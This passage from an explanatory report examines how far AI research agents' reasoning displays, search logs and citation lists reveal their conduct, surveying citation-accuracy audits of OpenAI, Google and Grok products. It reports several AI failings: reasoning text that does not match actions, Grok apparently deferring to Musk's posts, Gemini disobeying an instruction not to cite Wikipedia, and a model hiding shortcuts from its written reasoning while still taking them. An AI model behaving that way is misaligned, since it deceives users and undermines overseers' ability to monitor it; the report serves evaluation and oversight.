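A logged search query records something the agent did, because the model has to send the query to get results and the software that runs the search can record the exact text. A sentence of displayed reasoning doesn't have to match anything the agent did. An agent can write "I will check the official statistics" and never check them, or consult Musk's posts and write only about weighing both sides.

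The log is also easier to check than the hidden reasoning behind it, because people outside xAI can repeat the query about Musk and see what kind of posts it returns, but they can't repeat the reasoning. The search results may have changed since the original query.

The exact query in an API record is better evidence than the same words in a reasoning summary, like the one in the sample record from OpenAI's launch post, because a summarizer could have shortened or misreported them.

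Willison describes a case from July 2025 in which Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, produced text that looked like its own system prompt. He couldn't tell whether the text was really that prompt or the ordinary Grok 4's prompt, which the model could have found through a web search, because Grok 4 Heavy didn't show enough of how it reached its answer. A complete list of its searches would probably have settled the question.

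A query still shows only that the agent searched. Grok could have read Musk's posts and ignored them. To find out whether the posts influenced its answer, a tester would have to run the same question many times with and without those search results and compare the answers, as in the hint test.

The absence of a query is harder to interpret than its presence. A model that learned Musk's opinions in training could follow them without searching for them. Logs can also be incomplete, as they sometimes are for OpenAI's web search and xAI's multi-agent mode.

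xAI's correction makes this problem sharper. If the new line in the prompt stopped Grok from deferring to Musk, the searches would disappear. They would also disappear if Grok merely stopped looking up his views and continued to lean towards what it already knew of them. The second outcome would resemble Google's accident, in which the model wrote less about shortcuts while its solutions showed more signs of them. A tester could distinguish the two by comparing Grok's answers on topics where Musk's position is well known with its answers on similar topics where he has none.

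## Whether the sources shown support the report

The source list is the part of the display that users can best check for themselves, because they can open a cited page and look for the claim. They can't verify a model's reasoning by reading it.

The list of sources can still mislead readers in three ways. A cited page may not support the claim, as when a report on free buses states that traffic fell by 3% but cites a forecast. A claim may have no citation, so readers have no page to open. And a page may have influenced the report without being cited, like the American surveys in the invented run.

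### How auditors measure support

An auditor splits a report into separate factual claims, opens the sources and judges which claims each one supports. Suppose a short report on free buses lists a city audit (A), a newspaper article (B), a traffic forecast (C) and a university study (D). It makes five claims, all invented for this example:

| Claim | Source cited | Listed sources that support it |
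|---|---|---|
| Passenger numbers rose by 14% | A | A and B |
| Car traffic fell by 3% | C | None |
| Most new passengers used to walk | B | B and D |
| The scheme costs €12 million a year | None | A |
| Two nearby towns plan to copy it | D | B |

Audits use several measures, under varying names:

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | Share of citations that support their claim | 2 of 4, or 50% |
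| Citation coverage | Share of claims that have a citation | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| Unsupported claims | Share of claims that no listed source supports | 1 of 5, or 20% |
| Citation thoroughness | Accurate citations as a share of all the accurate citations the report could have given | 2 of 6, or 33% |

A report with one correct citation and 99 uncited claims would have a citation accuracy of 100%, so accuracy means little without coverage. When each cited claim has one citation, as here, multiplying accuracy and coverage gives the share of claims that a reader can confirm by following the citation, which is 80% × 50% = 40%. The claim about the two towns is not part of that 40% because the agent cited the wrong page, even though the newspaper supports the claim.

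These measures don't test whether the source itself is right. If the newspaper misreported a survey, the claim about walking would still pass.

### Audits of the three products

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI search and research tools on 303 questions, including the deep research modes of ChatGPT and Gemini but not Grok. The team, from Salesforce and Microsoft, collected the answers with browser scripts and reported results as of 27 August 2025. GPT-5 judged whether each source supported each statement. When people repeated 100 of these judgments, their verdicts correlated only moderately with GPT-5's (0.62).

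ChatGPT's sources supported its reports much better than Gemini's did. Citation accuracy was 79.1% for ChatGPT and 50.3% for Gemini. The share of relevant statements with no support in any listed source was 12.5% for ChatGPT and 53.6% for Gemini.

The Gemini scores may be unreliable. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in a table but 40.3% in the text. It also counts only about 24 statements per Gemini report and one citation for every five statements, or about five citations per report. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) found an average of 111 supported citations per report from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions were different, but the gap is so large that the scripts may have missed most of Gemini's citations.

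*ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) had tested all three companies' products a few months earlier, with 65 questions about AI research. GPT-4.1 extracted the claims and judged the citations. The citations were fairly accurate, but they covered 59% of Gemini's claims, 34% of OpenAI's and just over 30% in both of Grok's modes. Multiplying coverage by accuracy suggests that readers could confirm about half of Gemini's claims by following a citation, 29% of OpenAI's, and 22% to 25% of Grok's.

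Low coverage isn't always a fault. OpenAI's reports did best on the criteria experts wrote for each question, and Xu and colleagues suggest that valuable insights on open research problems often come from synthesis that no single source contains.

*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the newest audit to score all three companies separately. Researchers from the University of Science and Technology of China and the company Metastone asked research agents to write 100 encyclopedia articles, then compared them with recent Wikipedia entries that had passed the site's "Good Article" review. The agents' articles date from 15 to 19 December 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the cited pages supported them. OpenAI's product used the o3 model, which the company has since retired from its research API.

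The table gives the share of citations, or of cited statements, that each audit found to have support.

| Audit | Reports from | Judge | OpenAI | Google | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 84% | 86% | DeepSearch 69%, DeeperSearch 80% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | August 2025 | GPT-5 | 79% | 50% | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | December 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57% | Gemini 2.5 Pro 42%, Gemini 3 Pro 67% | DeepSearch 61% |

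The rankings change too much between audits to establish which company's citations are best. The lower scores in December don't show that the products got worse. Wang and colleagues attribute one agent's low score to how few citations it gives, so their measure seems to mix coverage with accuracy. Paywalls can also lower scores, and Wang and colleagues describe the measure as supplementary.

They also found that only 4% to 5% of statements from the three companies' products contradicted the cited page. In most of the failures, the page neither supported nor contradicted the claim, so the claim may be true, but the reader can't confirm it from that source.

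No published audit appears to cover these products as they stood in late 2026.

### Working links and missing facts

Software can test whether a link works without judging what the page means. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in an existing collection of reports. They found that 18.5% of the links in Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports failed, compared with 10.1% in OpenAI's. They then looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The archive had no record of 13.3% of all Gemini's links and 3.5% of all OpenAI's, which suggests that the agents invented most of these addresses. Some may have been real, because the archive is incomplete.

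This problem is relatively easy to fix. The team gave three models a tool for checking links while they answered questions, and the share of failed links dropped below 1%. These were ordinary models with web search, not deep research agents.

Working links can still lead to pages that don't contain the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in a research agent built at the accounting firm PwC. With GPT-5.4, nearly every link worked and 93.7% of the cited pages were on topic, but only 47.7% of the citations supported the claims they were cited for. The figure was 48.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google used for its April 2026 research agents. A model judged the citations, and the team reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

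A reader who checks only that a page exists and covers the right subject would accept many of these citations.

The models' citations were less likely to have factual support when the models searched more. When the team raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls from 2 to 10, the share of citations with factual support fell from 78.6% to 45.9%, and at a limit of 150 it was 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. In OpenAI's launch chart for deep research, pass rates on expert-level tasks rose with more searching. The two findings are compatible because a longer search can help an agent find the right answer but also leave it with more pages to confuse when it adds citations.

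The scoring may exaggerate the problem because it treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to support.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced how citations go wrong in three open-source systems. In each, several agents pass notes to a lead agent that assembles the report, and facts and citations can change along the way. The agents that summarised one page at a time made few mistakes, but in Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that wrote research notes from many results made a mistake in 70.8% of the sampled sentences.

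The lead agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of these were statements that its notes didn't support. In the rest, it had relied on a note without a citation, dropped the citation or kept too few citations. Hirsch and colleagues could trace each error to its origin because they could read every agent's notes. Developers using xAI's multi-agent mode can't do this, because xAI encrypts the other agents' work.

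### Pages read but not cited

The audits of finished reports can't measure how much an agent took from pages it didn't cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) approaches this question using chat logs donated by 613 people. The logs include the pages each search returned, whether or not the chatbot cited them.

ChatGPT cited 13.3% of these pages and Grok 1.8%. Grok 4.3 cited 25.5% when the team used it through the API, so the low figure may not apply to newer versions. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims had support only in a search result that the answer didn't cite. The chatbots may have learned some of these facts in training rather than from the search results. The logs also cover ordinary chat with web search, so the share for deep research could be quite different.

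In their test, Wang and colleagues told the agents not to use Wikipedia, since the task was to write an article that already existed there. Even so, 23.4% of the statements from the Gemini 3 Pro agent cited the original Wikipedia article. For OpenAI the figure was 0.8%, and for Grok it was zero.

Gemini's citations showed that it had not followed the instruction, which is a reason to show them. Grok's zero citations are less informative, because it could have read the article without citing it. A separate list of pages read, such as Gemini's, would help to settle this. Blocking a site in software, where the product allows it, is safer than asking the agent to avoid it.

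### The quality of Grok's sources

Even an accurate citation can lead to a poor source. In The Decoder's 2025 test, Grok's DeepSearch answered a question about AI news using X accounts that linked to spam. Grok seemed to have trouble reaching many mainstream news sites and relied heavily on X instead.

DeeperSearch spent about six and a half minutes on the same question and searched 19 sources. Its answer contained only four news items, three from The Guardian and one from a BBC post on X. The tester thought this answer was worse than DeepSearch's, and both left out important events. This was one person's test of one question, on a subject that attracts a lot of spam.

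No one appears to have repeated the test on a later version. The closest evidence is from Wang and colleagues, who found in December 2025 that Grok's citations supported its statements about as often as OpenAI's did. However, 11.4% of Grok's statements conflicted with the Wikipedia article, compared with 9.1% for OpenAI and 7.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Bad sources or model errors could explain some of this difference.

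Indicator's *who gets grokked the most* reports that Grok still relies on mainstream sources when it answers fact-checking requests on X. Those short public replies may not reflect how its research mode chooses sources.

Citation audits mostly miss this problem. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

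### Whether readers check

Visible citations let auditors catch errors, even if many of the citations are wrong. Auditors could measure these failures only because the products show their sources. The available evidence suggests that most other people rarely look at the sources.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a click rate of about 12% and a hover rate of about 22%. Satisfaction with most of the chatbots was above 4 out of 5.

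People check even less during everyday searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary. Someone who has waited 20 minutes for a report probably cares more about the answer, but no published study appears to have measured how often deep research users open the cited sources.

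Citations may also make people less careful. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people were more confident in their answers when the AI's responses included sources. That confidence would be misplaced if the sources didn't support the claims.

No one appears to have timed a full check of a deep research report, but the number of links gives an idea of the work involved. Rao and colleagues counted an average of 41 links per OpenAI report and 113 per Gemini report. If each link took two minutes to check, a full check would take about 80 minutes for an OpenAI report and nearly four hours for a Gemini report, so few people would do one.

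Checking a sample is more realistic. If 40% of the citations in a long report are bad, a reader who checks five at random has about a 92% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

But if only one of 41 citations is bad, checking five at random finds it about 12% of the time. A random sample is therefore a good way to judge whether a report is generally careless but a poor way to find one serious error. Someone deciding whether to make buses free should first check the claim about traffic, because the decision depends on it.

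A better display could make each check faster. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that every key claim in a report should link to specific evidence, and that a log of the agent's actions is not enough. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) presents an interface with a similar approach, where a reader selects a claim and sees excerpts grouped by whether they support or contradict it. The reader would not have to search a 60-page transport report for one figure, though the software could still choose a misleading excerpt.

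### What a source list leaves out

Readers who check every citation still learn nothing about the pages the agent never found. Search systems filter out many pages before the agent chooses what to read. In Amani and colleagues' chat logs, a search returned an average of 14 pages to ChatGPT and 9 to Grok, and ten websites supplied 21% of ChatGPT's results and 32% of Grok's. Different search systems also find different pages. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites an audit that found little overlap between the sources used by Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini.

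In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent covered 31% of the facts in the Wikipedia articles, the highest share in the test, while OpenAI's covered 25% and Grok's 21%. On parasitic ants, every agent included the general definitions but missed precise figures such as gene counts. Some of these omissions may have been reasonable, but a reader can't tell from a list of sources whether the agent left a fact out deliberately or failed to find it.

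The wording of a question can also steer the search away from opposing evidence. Many of the debate questions in the DeepTRACE audit, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", assumed an answer. ChatGPT's deep research gave only one side in 54.7% of its answers to debate questions, and Gemini's did so in 80.1%.

The source list also doesn't show which pages the agent found but couldn't open. The DeepTRACE team's own software failed to read about 15% of the sources because of paywalls or missing pages. An agent that can't open a study of free buses may cite a news article about it instead. The reader sees the article in the list but doesn't learn that the agent never read the study.

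A list of pages read can include pages that the agent opened and rejected, but it doesn't show why the agent rejected them. For example, the agent might have left out a city audit that found no change in traffic because the audit was outdated, covered the wrong streets or contradicted the rest of the report. If the agent rejected the audit after reading only a search snippet, the audit may not appear in the list.
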